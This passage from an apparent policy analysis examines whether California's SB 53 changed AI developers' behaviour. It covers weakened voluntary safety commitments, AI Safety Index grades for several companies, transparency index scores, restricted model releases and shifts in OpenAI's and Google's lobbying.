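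The evidence does not show why xAI dropped the limits. The company may have decided that the tests measured danger poorly, and MASK's limit was so loose that dropping it removed little protection. Even then, xAI could have replaced the old limits with better ones.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop work unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

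Competition explains Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes better than fear of a fine does. Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It had already separated that policy from its SB 53 framework, so it had little to gain legally from weakening it. In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors.

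In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later it publicly weakened its own commitment in a new version of its policy, with a change log. The law can make such changes more visible when the commitment is in an official framework, but it does not prevent them.

California may be able to reduce developers' incentive to write vague frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues identified the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state still has to make as it implements SB 53. If officials ask for measurable thresholds, companies will find it harder to satisfy the state with a general promise to manage risk. Officials would need firm legal grounds to ask for them, since the law does not set a minimum level of detail.

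### What the transparency indices measured

The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison between companies. A panel of seven experts reviewed 37 indicators in six areas for nine developers, using public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a company survey. Each expert graded only the areas they were qualified to judge. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The index did not cover Microsoft.

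| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |

The grades did not generally improve after SB 53 took effect. Between the winter 2025 edition and summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's at C. If the law had strongly raised standards, more of the developers it targets would probably have improved.

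The index was not designed to test this, however. The institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, the panel gained a member, and experts could weight each indicator as they chose. A company's grade could therefore fall because of a defence contract even as its model testing improved. xAI also skipped the survey for the first time since the index began, so reviewers had less information about it. One panel member leads Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, and the institute itself favours stronger safety measures.

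Comparing companies that have safety frameworks with those that don't also doesn't settle whether American law had an effect. The five US developers in the index had published frameworks, while Mistral of France and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not. But all five US companies had published safety policies before SB 53 took effect, so the difference between the two groups is older than the law.

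The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed the indicators. It came out before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline but can't show what the law achieved. Its scores also cover subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as training data.

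### Withheld models and changes in lobbying

The best-known restrictions on new models in 2026 came from Anthropic and the federal government, not from state law. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In June it released Fable 5, a model with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export-control rules. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. SB 53 does not give California the power to order comparable restrictions.

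A state law could still delay a release indirectly, for example if a company needed another week to finish a test it had voluntarily promised to run. Companies rarely explain short delays, so outsiders would probably not learn of one.

The lobbying of OpenAI, which once opposed SB 1047, is clearer evidence of state influence. On 2 June 2026 (the date given by the Institute for Security and Technology), it published a blueprint for federal law that cites and is partly based on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI urged Congress to build on the states' "harmonized approaches". The blueprint came soon after the laws spread to other states, and OpenAI had not previously supported such a law before a governor signed it.

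However, Trump had signed an order on AI security the day before, and Congress was considering its own bill, so OpenAI had a strong reason to influence federal law that month. Supporting the state model also adds relatively little burden for OpenAI, because it already has to follow SB 53.

Google has proposed yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Established audit firms would first check companies' procedures and later their compliance with common standards. This resembles the audit Illinois will require from 2028, but Google wants a new standards body to oversee the audits. The proposal would subject developers to more outside scrutiny than SB 53 requires. Google could also benefit if a single national audit replaced separate state ones.
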